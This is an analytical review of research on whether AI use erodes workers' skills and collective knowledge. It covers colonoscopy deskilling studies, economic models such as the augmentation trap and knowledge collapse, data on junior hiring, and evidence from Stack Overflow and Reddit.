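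Baldeo's conclusion is plausible, and it fits the experiments on learners, in which people who asked for finished answers tended to do worst. But her participants chose how to use AI, and people who know a subject well can find more to object to in its answers and would probably be more confident without it too. AfroTech reported that she recruited participants through LinkedIn, online forums and direct invitations, so they may not resemble office workers in general. She also runs the company that publicised the study, ID Quotient Advisory Group (2026).

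Confidence can also change when ability doesn't. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people became more confident when they had a chatbot, even though it was wrong about half the time. Someone may also lose confidence without losing ability, because she has seen a better answer than her own and now has a more accurate view of her limits. The Polish study has weaknesses, but it did measure what the doctors found. To find out whether office workers are losing skills, researchers would need to give them the same unaided tasks before they start using AI and again a year or so later, and compare them with similar colleagues who had not used it.

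### Which skills are worth keeping?

Even a real loss of skill is not necessarily bad. Engineers no longer need slide rules, and hardly anyone thinks engineering is worse for it. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care* notes that some regard deskilling as an inevitable part of making medicine cheaper and more efficient. Van de Sande and colleagues prefer to call it "skill reallocation". They argue that if AI reliably spots growths, a doctor can spend less effort watching every frame and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading.

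One side of the argument, as described in expert reactions collected by the Science Media Centre, is "who cares if more cancer is identified". This argument is stronger the more often the AI is available, because the lost skill then matters in fewer procedures. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose a clinic gained 8.1 points whenever the AI was on and lost 6.0 whenever it was off, as in Poland. It would find adenomas in more patients overall if the AI was on for at least 43% of colonoscopies. But if doctors in the trials' control groups had already lost those 6 points, the gain from AI over their original skill level would be only 2.1 points, and it would have to be on for at least 74%. Both thresholds are too uncertain for a clinic to plan with.

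A more general test is whether people still need the skill to check the AI, to do the task themselves when it fails, or to learn something else. Losing a skill that serves none of these purposes is probably acceptable.

Doctors still need to search the bowel themselves because the AI does not find everything. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports smaller or less consistent benefits from AI for advanced adenomas and for sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can become cancerous. A doctor who looks only where the software points will miss the growths it overlooks. Doctors would need this skill less if the software became good enough at finding those growths.

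How well people need to maintain a skill they hand over to AI depends on how long the work can wait if the AI fails. A clinic can postpone most colonoscopies until the next day if its software breaks down. A pilot needs to stay in practice because she has to land the plane even when the automation fails. An office that uses AI to prepare monthly reports may need only one or two people who could take over the work, and they might have time to relearn it.

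The person who delegates a task may not be the one who needs to learn from it, so the loss is easy to overlook. A senior lawyer who has drafted hundreds of ordinary contracts can hand the next one to an AI system with little effect on her own skill, but her trainee, like the later supervisors Bainbridge described, would miss out on the practice. Old methods may not always be the best way to learn, however. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained with AI did better on later measures of quality, though the study covered only six doctors.

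The test often gives different results for different parts of a skill. A nurse who uses software to calculate a drug dose may never again need to do the full calculation on paper, but she needs to know roughly what the dose should be, or she won't notice when someone has typed the patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms.

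## Why would an employer adopt AI that erodes its workers' skills?

An employer may profit from adopting an AI system even if it knows the system will make its workers less capable, because the gains come first. Suppose the system adds £15,000 a year to a firm's profits for four years. By then the workers have lost so much skill that the firm makes £5,000 a year less than it would have without AI, permanently. The firm compares these gains and losses by discounting future money. At a rate of 10%, £1,100 a year from now is worth £1,000 today.

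| Discount rate | Gains, valued today | Losses, valued today | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £47,500 | £34,200 | about +£13,000 |
| 4% | £54,400 | £106,900 | about −£52,000 |

If each payment falls at the end of the year, a firm that discounts at 10% adopts the system and a firm that discounts at 4% does not, although both foresee the same loss of skill. The decision changes at a discount rate of about 7.5%. These figures are illustrative, and none of the economic models uses them.

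Many employers seem to expect AI to erode some of their workers' skills. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a Boston Consulting Group survey in which about half of business leaders said they already saw deskilling. More than 60% expected it to become a real threat within three to five years. The survey recorded opinions and did not test skills, but the responses suggest that some firms adopt AI despite knowing that it may erode skills.

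### A model of the employer's choice

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, built a mathematical model of this decision. A manager chooses how intensively a worker uses AI, from *u* = 0 (not at all) to *u* = 1 (for everything). If the worker's skill is *S*, her output is

(1 − *u*) × *S* + *u* × (α + β*S* − γ*u*)

The first part is what she produces herself and the second is what she produces with AI. The AI's contribution includes α, which is the same for a novice and an expert, and β*S*, which grows with expertise. Software that fills in standard letters has a high α and a low β. A diagnostic system that lists several possible diseases has a higher β, because an experienced doctor can spot the implausible ones. The last term, γ*u*, makes each increase in use less productive than the one before.

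Using AI also reduces practice. If *M* is the skill the worker would have without AI, her skill changes each year by

κ × [*M* × (1 − *u*) − *S*]

where κ sets how fast she learns and forgets. If she hands a quarter of her work to AI for long enough, her skill settles at three quarters of *M*. This is a strong assumption, because it means that she learns nothing from working with AI.

The manager wants to maximise the discounted total of future output, so she increases AI use until the extra output today no longer makes up for the skill lost later. In the simplest case, β = 1, output is *S* + α*u* − γ*u*². The paper's equations imply that the manager uses some AI whenever α is greater than κ*M*/(δ + κ), where δ is her discount rate. But output ends up higher than before AI only if α is greater than *M* + γ*u*. If α falls between these two values, the manager adopts AI and the worker eventually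 produces less than before.

For example, let *M* and γ both be 1, κ be 0.3 and the discount rate be 10%. The manager adopts AI if α is above 0.75, but long-run output rises only if α is above 1.25. With α = 1, she uses AI for an eighth of the work. Output jumps by 11%, drops below its old level after almost seven years and settles 1.6% below that level. Total discounted output is still 1.6% higher than without AI, because the early gains outweigh the later losses.

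Caosun and Aral call this steady-state loss, and it is their model's first main result. Warning employers about deskilling may therefore change nothing, because the manager in the model already knows exactly how much skill the worker will lose.

### When the worker ends up worse off

The second result concerns a manager and a worker who plan over different periods. Caosun and Aral use a discount rate of 33% for a manager who expects to stay for three years, and 10% for a worker planning a ten-year career. Applying these rates to the example above gives the following results.

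| | Worker chooses | Manager chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 12.5% | 26% |
| Change in output at first | +11% | +19% |
| Time until output falls below its old level | 6.9 years | 4.5 years |
| Change in output in the long run | −1.6% | −6.9% |
| Change in the worker's discounted lifetime output | +1.6% | −0.3% |

The manager would expect to leave before output falls below its old level. By the manager's reckoning, AI raises the value of the worker's output by about 7%, but the worker does slightly worse over her working life than if the firm had never adopted it, an outcome called the augmentation trap. In Caosun and Aral's own illustration, which uses different values, the manager also chooses nearly twice as much AI use as the worker would (0.26 against 0.14), and the worker's skill settles at 0.75 instead of 0.86.

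Even a patient employer can adopt AI that erodes its workers' skills if those skills are valuable to the workers outside the job. A software engineer in a city with many employers needs her skills to change jobs, but her current firm gains nothing from that, so it ignores it when deciding how much AI she should use.

In Caosun and Aral's model, a worker who sets her own AI use can never fall into the trap, because she could have chosen not to use AI at all. This assumes that people can resist help that will harm them later. Singh and colleagues cite research by Poulidis and co-authors (2025) in which learners asked for too much help even when they understood its long-term harm. Caosun and Aral also measure the worker's welfare mainly by her output, as if her pay depended on it. A worker on a fixed salary might lose nothing until she has to look for another job.

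The third result applies when β is below 1, meaning that AI adds less to an expert's work than to a beginner's. Beginners then use AI most and practise least, which makes them depend on it even more. Under some conditions, workers who start below a certain skill level end up with no skill, while those who start above it reach their full potential. In Caosun and Aral's illustration, that level is a third of full potential. It is higher when the manager is more impatient, so a small difference in her incentives can determine whether a worker of middling skill loses it all or reaches full potential.

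The fall to zero follows from assuming that people learn nothing from working with AI. That assumption fits poorly with the experiment in which programmers understood code they had produced with a chatbot better than code they had never seen. But a gap could still open between beginners and experts if beginners merely learned more slowly.

A more serious objection is that the model holds the AI's abilities constant. Suppose that better AI ends the firm's losses in the opening example after ten years. The net value at 4% becomes about +£32,000, so the patient firm adopts it too. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that improving AI could make full automation worthwhile. They add that users may also check AI output less as they get used to it, which would lower β and make a beneficial use harmful.

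In the model, whether AI harms workers therefore depends on the tool and how people work with it, as well as on the occupation. Caosun and Aral suggest that entry-level financial analysts who use a language model for drafting may be worse off, while experienced doctors who use diagnostic AI may be better off. They also expect full automation to be profitable for data entry but not for scripting customer service. These are plausible guesses, because Caosun and Aral did not estimate α and β for any of these jobs.

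### Effort, departures and mentors

In Caosun and Aral's model, a manager directly controls how much of the work goes to AI. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026), the worker decides how hard to work, and better AI gives her a reason to work less. This can lower output because people who make less effort build less skill, an effect that resembles steady-state loss. Output can also fall even if nobody loses any skill, because the AI sometimes fails and the worker has come to rely on it.

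An invented example illustrates the second mechanism. Total input *x* is the worker's effort plus the AI's help, and output is *x* − *x*²/2. Each unit of effort lowers the worker's payoff by 0.2. She must choose her effort before she knows whether the AI will work, which it does 80% of the time.

| AI's help when it works | Effort | Average output | Output minus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
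| None | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The better AI lowers output by a sixth compared with no AI. The worker is still better off because she saves more in effort than she loses in output, but an employer that cares only about output is worse off. This conflict is the reverse of the one in the augmentation trap. An employer that judged AI systems by their best answers could pay more for the one that lowered its output.

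In Aouad and colleagues' model, better AI lowers output only if returns to input diminish at an accelerating rate, so that the loss of effort outweighs what the AI adds. Output could rise if better AI also failed less often. The researchers advise tracking how much an AI system's quality varies as well as its average.

Singh and colleagues also separate how good an AI system is when it works from how often it works, but they have the firm choose how involved to keep a worker who is less productive than the AI. Involving her reduces output today but preserves skill the firm will need when the AI fails. If failures are rare, that benefit may be small. Suppose the AI fails 5% of the time and practice would raise the share of tasks a worker can complete alone from 60% to 70%. Average output would rise by only half a percentage point, unless work during a failure was unusually valuable.

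If workers can't leave, the firm in this model involves its least skilled workers most in the work, because they have the furthest to go before they become useful substitutes for the AI. When workers can move and firms can't compete on pay, perhaps because salary bands are fixed, a firm can attract them by offering jobs that teach more. It then has reason to favour more skilled workers for these jobs, because they lose less output when they do the work themselves and their extra skill is worth more to other employers. Competition could therefore protect the skills of workers who are already good at the job while beginners get less practice.

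Economists have long thought that firms invest too little in skills that workers can take elsewhere. Gary Becker argued in 1962 that workers would have to pay for such training themselves, usually by accepting lower wages while they learned. Singh and colleagues find that workers' ability to change jobs reduces investment in skill when workers give little attention to what a job teaches, but not necessarily when they give it a lot. One firm may also invest in training while an otherwise identical firm hires workers the first has trained.

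*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models how tacit knowledge passes from one generation of workers to the next, which the models above do not. Tacit knowledge is the practical know-how that people acquire by working together and struggle to write down. In Ide's model, each person starts as a novice, who learns by working for an expert, and then becomes an expert, who may teach other novices.

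Suppose the best lawyer in a city needs four trainees for routine work. If all four learn to work as she does, the next generation has four lawyers as good as she is. If AI does half of that work, she needs only two trainees, and the other two join a weaker firm. Output rises at once, because the AI is better at routine work and the weaker firm can now find staff. But the next generation has two excellent lawyers instead of four, and those two will train fewer people. So the profession can improve more slowly even if the number of entry-level jobs doesn't fall.

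The displaced trainees would pay to stay with the best lawyer, but they have no savings and can't borrow against future earnings, so the lowest wage they can accept is zero. They can offer only their labour in exchange for training, and automation reduces its value. Real trainees do sometimes pay for training or take loans for professional courses, which would weaken this effect.

Ide also describes how AI could instead spread knowledge faster. If AI reduces the time the best lawyer spends supervising each case, she may take on so many more cases that she needs more trainees than before. He thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, but that evidence measures young workers' employment, not whom they learn from.

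### Are firms hiring fewer beginners?

Training also depends on firms hiring beginners. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's productivity gains come from experts who trained before AI, while the supply of their successors is shrinking. The most detailed evidence on that supply comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The study uses payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month from ADP, a payroll provider, and ranks occupations by how exposed their tasks are to language models.

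Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. In July 2025 the gap was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

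The gap arose because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs, not because more of them were leaving. The declines were also concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to complete tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to learn or to improve their own work. One would expect this pattern if AI were replacing beginners' work, but it does not establish that AI is doing so.

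There are several reasons for caution, most of which Brynjolfsson and colleagues report themselves. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the fall to 9 points. It is hard to know which figure to prefer, because something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted education during the pandemic, or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that universities teach.

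The exposed occupations had also done unusually well early in the pandemic. About 13 points of their relative decline since mid-2020 reversed that boom, and another 17 took them below where they had started. The biggest concern is that a national survey shows a gap of only 2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, which could be chance, while a similar calculation from the payroll data shows 13. The researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), describes the results as patterns, not estimates of what AI caused.

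Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in the share of new hires who are junior. It makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so firms may prefer people who already know the job. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The occupations most exposed to AI were largely the ones people could do from home (a rank correlation of 0.77). When they considered AI and remote work separately, a large difference in exposure to either predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

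The timing supports them. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Lambert and Schindler also cite an estimate by Emanuel and co-authors that remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among young American graduates since 2019. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026) describes research by the economist Joshua Mask, who found lower pay for new workers in jobs suited to remote work but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI.

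When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for remote work, the 18-point gap shrank only to 15 points. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. They suspect their results differ from Lambert and Schindler's because Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls. The gap kept growing into 2026, years after the main shift to remote work, which is some evidence that AI played a role. But firms may adjust their hiring slowly, and remote work may have made it easier to hand junior tasks to AI, so both explanations could be true.

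Other evidence on beginners and graduates is mixed. Lambert and Schindler cite a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that linked surveys of AI use to official employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) collects several recent indicators. In May 2026, entry-level postings on the American job site Indeed were 7.5% lower than a year earlier, while senior postings were 14.7% higher. But American employers surveyed in spring 2026 planned to hire 5.6% more new graduates, after an autumn survey had pointed to a small fall. The OECD concluded that the role of language models in young people's difficulties "appears to be limited".

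The decline in junior hiring may not last even if AI caused it. Catrinescu extended Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with junior and senior staff. In her main scenario, firms need fewer juniors at first, but later use juniors with AI to do work that once required seniors, and the junior share of staff rises from 58% to 66% by 2035. Firms still develop fewer experts, because juniors get less practice on the difficult tasks that AI can't yet do. This forecast rests on assumed rates of adoption and AI progress, so its dates deserve little confidence. But it shows that a recovery in junior hiring would not prove that firms were training as many experts as before.

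Hiring fewer trainees reduces the future supply of experts whether the cause is remote work or AI, but the remedy depends on the cause. University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* describes the problem as organisational, because firms can redesign hybrid work around training and mentoring. That would help much less with beginners whose tasks AI had replaced.

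### Which assumptions have researchers tested?

The hiring data cannot confirm the augmentation trap, which concerns existing workers who lose skill by using AI. A firm might hire fewer beginners because it needs less routine work done, even if AI harmed no one's skills. The models rest on several assumptions, some much better supported than others.

| Assumption | Model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
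| AI raises output at first | Caosun and Aral | Field experiments support it for some tasks |
| Beginners gain most from AI | Caosun and Aral's third result | Mixed |
| AI use reduces unassisted skill | Caosun and Aral; Singh and colleagues | Good for some learners, weak for experienced professionals |
| Skill returns slowly after AI use stops | Caosun and Aral's illustrations | No direct measurement |
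| Short-sighted managers choose more AI use | Caosun and Aral | No direct test |
| Workers choose jobs for the skills they build | Singh and colleagues | Surveys about career choices, not about AI use |
| Automation sends beginners to weaker mentors | Ide | Anecdotes, and studies of other economic shocks |

Catrinescu cites an experiment in which AI raised the productivity of the least experienced customer-support agents by 34%, compared with 14% on average. But Aouad and colleagues cite two studies, of a university debate competition and of mathematics learning, in which stronger students gained more. Both results can be right, since β probably differs between tasks. Neither measures β directly, because beginners may also gain more by using the tool more.

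The augmentation trap depends heavily on how quickly skills fade and return, which the colonoscopy studies do not settle. Caosun and Aral often set κ at 0.3 in their illustrations, which means that a worker who stops using AI takes about 2.3 years to recover half of the skill she lost. If skills faded and returned within weeks, a manager would see the damage while still in the job and could reverse it cheaply, so the trap would be much less likely.

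To test the role of managers' incentives, Caosun and Aral propose that firms randomly reward some managers for short-term output and others for results over several years, then compare how much AI their teams use. They also suggest randomly varying AI use within a firm and testing workers without it at the start and every six months afterwards. An AI outage would provide a cruder test, since heavy users would have to work without AI and could be compared with colleagues who rarely rely on it.

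## Can good advice for each person reduce what society knows?

When people work something out for themselves, some of what they learn is useful to strangers, but they ignore this benefit when deciding whether to do the work. A programmer who tracks down an obscure bug does it to repair her own software, but if she posts the solution online, she also saves time for everyone who runs into the bug later. If an AI system makes the repair for her, she is better off, but nobody posts the solution. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what could happen if a whole society delegated such work to AI.

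### Learning for oneself and for others

In the model, a good decision requires general knowledge, which is useful to everyone, and context-specific knowledge about one's own case. An investor needs to understand shares and bonds, and to know how much risk she can tolerate and when she will need the money. Her effort to learn produces both kinds of knowledge at once. She benefits from everything she learns about her own case, but her contribution to general knowledge is too small to help her noticeably, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to try. The AI system supplies only context-specific knowledge.

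Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar represent each kind of knowledge as an estimate of an unknown number, which is good enough if it falls within one unit of the truth. The precision of the estimate, τ, is 1 divided by the variance of its error. The probability that the estimate is good enough is

G(τ) = 2Φ(√τ) − 1

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve is below *z*. Raising precision from 1 to 4 lifts the probability of success from 68% to 95%. The slope of this curve, *g*(τ), is the gain from a little more precision, and it falls about ninefold, from 0.242 to 0.027. Someone whose AI system has already taken her from 1 to 4 therefore has much less reason to find out more for herself.

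Each person chooses the effort *e* at which a little more would cost her as much as it gains her. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is

*D* × G(*X*) × *k* × *g*(*P* + *ke* + *A*) = *e*^(α − 1)

The right-hand side is the cost of a little more effort, and α, which is greater than 1, sets how steeply that cost rises. On the left, *X* is the precision of society's general knowledge, and *P* + *ke* + *A* is the precision of her knowledge about her own case. She starts with *P*, gains *k* from each unit of effort *e* and gets *A* from the AI. *D* is the extra value of getting both estimates right rather than only the general one. More general knowledge raises G(*X*) and so makes effort more rewarding, while better AI lowers *g* and makes effort less rewarding.

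General knowledge in the next period is

*X*(next) = 1 / [Σ² + 1 / (*X* + *cNe*)]

Here *N* is the number of people who share what they learn, *c* is how much each unit of effort adds to general knowledge, and Σ² is how much the world changes between periods, for example because new diseases appear. If Σ² were zero, general knowledge could never decline. So the model suits medicine or finance better than geometry, where old results stay true.

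An invented example shows how useful advice can end up harming the people who receive it. Suppose *D*, *k* and *P* are 1, α is 2, *cN* is 10 and Σ² is 0.25, and only people who get both estimates right gain anything. General knowledge then settles at a level that depends on the AI's precision.

| AI's precision | Effort | General estimate right | Own-case estimate right | Both right | Payoff minus cost of effort |
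|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.171 | 83% | 72% | 60% | 0.585 |
| 1 | 0.075 | 76% | 85% | 65% | 0.646 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 61% | 95% | 58% | 0.579 |
| 8 | 0.0004 | 28% | 99.7% | 28% | 0.277 |

These are long-run figures. When an AI with a precision of 3 first arrives, the share of people who get both estimates right jumps from 60% to 79%, because they still have all the general knowledge earlier people built up. The share then falls as that knowledge goes out of date, but about ten periods pass before people are worse off than they would have been without AI, which would be a decade if each period were a year.

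### The conditions for collapse

Whether general knowledge can disappear altogether depends on the elasticity of effort, 1/(α − 1), which is the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar prove that a self-reinforcing trap at zero knowledge exists if this elasticity is above 4 but not if it is below 4. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% cut in the reward would reduce effort by about a third.

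The number 4 comes from comparing the effort people make with the effort needed to keep a very small stock of knowledge from shrinking. Suppose the stock falls to a quarter of its size. The reward for effort halves, because the chance of getting the general estimate right shrinks with the square root of the stock. The effort needed to maintain the stock falls to a sixteenth, because vague knowledge goes out of date more slowly than precise knowledge. With an elasticity of 4, halving the reward also cuts effort to a sixteenth. With an elasticity of 5, effort falls to a thirty-second, which is too little to keep the stock from shrinking again.

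Above 4, the outcome depends on the AI's precision. If precision is below a critical level, society settles at either high general knowledge or none, depending on whether it starts above or below a tipping point. Better AI raises the tipping point, so society must start with more knowledge to avoid losing it all. If precision is above the critical level, general knowledge disappears however much society starts with. The change at the critical level is abrupt, because the high-knowledge outcome still has well above zero knowledge when it stops being possible.

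When the elasticity is below 4, any society with some general knowledge settles at a single positive level of it. This is the case in the invented example, where the elasticity is 1. Better AI still lowers that level. Long-run welfare, meaning the average payoff after the cost of effort, rises with the AI's precision up to a point and then falls towards zero. In the example, it peaks at a precision of about 1.2. The peak can also be at zero precision, in which case any AI advice lowers long-run welfare.

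The proof that welfare has a single peak assumes that people who make no effort and have no AI are still right about their own case at least 48% of the time. On harder questions, welfare could switch between rising and falling more than once. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that social media posts presented these conditional results as proof that AI will destroy human knowledge.

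In the model, sharing what people learn more widely always helps. A larger *N* raises general knowledge, which makes effort more rewarding, and the extra effort raises general knowledge further. A larger *N* also lowers the tipping point. But when the elasticity is above 4, the precision of AI that a society can withstand grows only with the logarithm of *N*. In a very large community, sharing with ten times as many people would raise this critical level by little more than 1 unit. Better sharing could therefore delay the decline as AI improves, but not stop it.

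In *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, the economist Fetzer argues that the problem is worse than the model suggests, because companies can sell predictions about a particular person or case but earn little from checking claims and adding to shared knowledge. He wants public institutions to reward that work. His claim that this imbalance is built into modern capitalism goes well beyond the model, but his proposal fits the model's most dependable result.

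### Making AI advice less accurate on purpose

If very accurate advice erodes general knowledge, a government might want to make the advice less accurate. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar show how it could do this by adding random noise to the AI's recommendations. If the AI's precision is *A* and the noise has precision *n*, the advice people receive has precision 1 / (1/*A* + 1/*n*). For example, noise with a precision of 4/3 would reduce the precision of the advice from 4 to 1.

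Where collapse is possible, the best policy has two phases. The government first suppresses AI recommendations completely, so that people learn for themselves and general knowledge recovers to a safe level. It then allows the recommendations again but permanently caps their precision at the level that maximises welfare. If general knowledge is already high enough, the first phase is unnecessary. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes the first phase as a temporary moratorium and adds that other ways of reducing people's reliance on AI may also work.

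The calculation compares policies by average welfare over an infinite future, so losses during a moratorium do not affect the result, however long it lasts. But patients who received worse advice for several years would have good reason to object.

The cap also leaves little room for error. In very large communities, the best cap on precision is 1/α of the level that causes collapse. Collapse requires an elasticity above 4, which means that α is below 1.25, so the best cap is more than 80% of the level that causes collapse. A regulator who overestimated that level by 25% would set the cap too high to prevent collapse.

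A more practical objection is that the model assumes people know exactly how noisy the advice is and give it the right weight. If people followed deliberately degraded advice as readily as Shaw and Nave's volunteers followed a rigged chatbot, they would make more mistakes without learning much more.

Kallel and El Louadi add that no company wants to make its product worse, and that a country leading in AI has little interest in an international cap. Regulators would also struggle to define accuracy, which varies by task. They think rules for particular professions are more realistic, and that sharing validated human knowledge more widely is a much better policy than limiting accuracy. They seem right about sharing, since it raises welfare in the model whatever the elasticity of effort, while a cap helps only if the regulator knows roughly where to set it.

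### How much the results depend on the assumptions

The basic model assumes that AI never creates general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the assumption most vulnerable to contrary evidence. They cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures any biologist can use, and comparable systems in mathematics and weather prediction.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar anticipated this objection. In an extension of their model, AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge each period through "synthetic data", which it generates without human effort. General knowledge can then no longer settle at zero, although more accurate personal advice still lowers it. They expect synthetic data to work best where a computer can verify the results, as in games and formal proofs. Their examples include AI systems that prove theorems using proof-checking software. But a proven theorem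 stays true, so the model applied little to mathematics in the first place. To answer the main worry, AI would have to produce reliable new knowledge about subjects that change, such as diseases and markets.

AI might not have to produce much general knowledge to make up for the loss. In the invented example, an AI with a precision of 8 cut the long-run payoff from 0.585 to 0.277. If it also supplied general knowledge at about 7% of the rate people did before AI, the payoff would return to 0.585. People would still have less general knowledge than before, but the first bits of it are worth the most. The example's numbers are arbitrary, so the 7% means nothing by itself. But the example suggests that the claim about welfare is more fragile than the claim about knowledge.

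AI may also help people share what they learn. A doctor could use it to turn a difficult case into a published report that she would otherwise not have time to write. In a second extension of the model, better AI increases *N*. General knowledge in this version still vanishes as AI becomes extremely precise if the help with sharing grows slowly enough, but nobody has measured how fast it grows.

The model also assumes that everyone is alike and makes decisions for only one period. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that this leaves out older experts who spend their time preserving and passing on knowledge. She compares them to grandmothers, who in every human population studied have helped to raise the young after their own childbearing years. An AI that diagnoses patients well doesn't reduce a retired surgeon's reason to write a textbook, because she isn't writing it to treat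 her next patient.

Robbins is right that even a few such people would keep general knowledge from getting stuck at zero, because they would contribute something however little everyone else did. But the mathematics is the same as for synthetic data, so general knowledge would still fall as AI improved. There may also eventually be fewer of these people if AI keeps trainees away from the best experts, as in Ide's model.

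Kallel and El Louadi's most important criticism is that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort, which probably differs a great deal between fields. If an AI makes effort slightly less rewarding, someone choosing a pension or fixing a spreadsheet can cut theirs by a third, but a surgeon can't, because she has to train for years to get a licence and could be sued for negligence. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar make a similar point about professional standards in medicine.

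The threshold of 4 depends on the assumption that a person who makes half the effort contributes half as much general knowledge. If contributions were proportional to the square of effort, the threshold would be 2, and if they were proportional to its square root, it would be 8. People may stop writing up their solutions long before they stop solving problems, which would make collapse easier.

Kallel and El Louadi propose estimating how people respond by comparing how much teams or firms share publicly when they adopt capable AI at different times. They would separate people who contribute less from people who stop altogether, since they think the second group matters more for collapse. They acknowledge that this would measure only the short-run effect of AI on public contributions, which is not quite the elasticity in the model.

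Baumann, Akçay and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning for a different reason in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*. In their model, people choose between doing the work themselves, using AI and doing nothing. The AI gets worse as developers train it on its own earlier output, a process called model collapse, and welfare can end up lower than before AI.

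The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in 1988 that easy copying from other people may leave a population no better off in a changing world, because too few people check what is still true. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reports that Collins and co-authors (2026) found the same result when people copy from an AI system, but not when people who notice that a copied answer has failed go back and learn for themselves. The danger may therefore depend less on how much people copy than on whether they find out when the answers are wrong.

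### Evidence from Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Most of the evidence that AI reduces public contributions comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Del Rio-Chanona and co-authors (2024) found that activity there fell by 25%, relative to comparison sites, within six months of ChatGPT's release. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) notes that the drop was largest for the most widely used programming languages, and that another study found it concentrated among newer users. Both patterns would be expected if people were asking ChatGPT instead, because its training data included the most text about popular languages and it could answer beginners' questions most easily.

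In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined which questions disappeared. They collected more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025 and used an AI system to rate the difficulty of 54,600 of those about the programming language Python.

| Share of Python questions | Before ChatGPT | Three years after |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33% (average) | 7% |
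| Intermediate | 53% (average) | 35% |
| Advanced | 15% (level from which the share rose) | 54% |

The share of easier questions fell mostly in subjects on which Stack Overflow already had a lot of material. This is fairly reassuring if the lost questions mostly repeated old ones, since another question about how to write a loop adds little to shared knowledge.

But these are shares of a shrinking total, so a higher share doesn't show that people are producing as much advanced knowledge as before. If the total fell by more than 72%, the number of advanced questions would fall even if their share rose from 15% to 54%.

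A smaller site shows how hard it is to identify the cause of a decline. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) studied a site for people who build software on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. Questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the median wait for a first answer rose from about three hours to almost 13. The decline could be due to AI, but a cryptocurrency slump also began in 2022, and questions had fallen by 64% during an earlier slump from 2018 to 2020, well before ChatGPT. The site's records don't show how much of the recent decline each caused.

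In some online communities, people kept asking one another for help after ChatGPT was released. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 communities on the discussion site Reddit that give advice on subjects such as law, tax and computer problems with 90 hobby communities, such as those for knitting. From the six months starting in December 2021 to the same six months a year later, posts to the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby communities. The researchers could rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts became slightly more common, but the increase was too small to hide even the smallest decline reported for Reddit.

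They then repeated the analysis at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could not have had an effect, and found differences as large as those other researchers had attributed to ChatGPT. Different kinds of communities were already diverging before its release. In communities for idle curiosity, for example, posts fell by 18% after the release, but they had been falling at about that rate before.

This is a good reason to distrust small declines on any website. It is a weaker reason to doubt the Stack Overflow result, because the false effects came from Reddit and the main comparison ended in May 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots. ChatGPT may have been a better substitute for a programming forum than for one about leases or tax.

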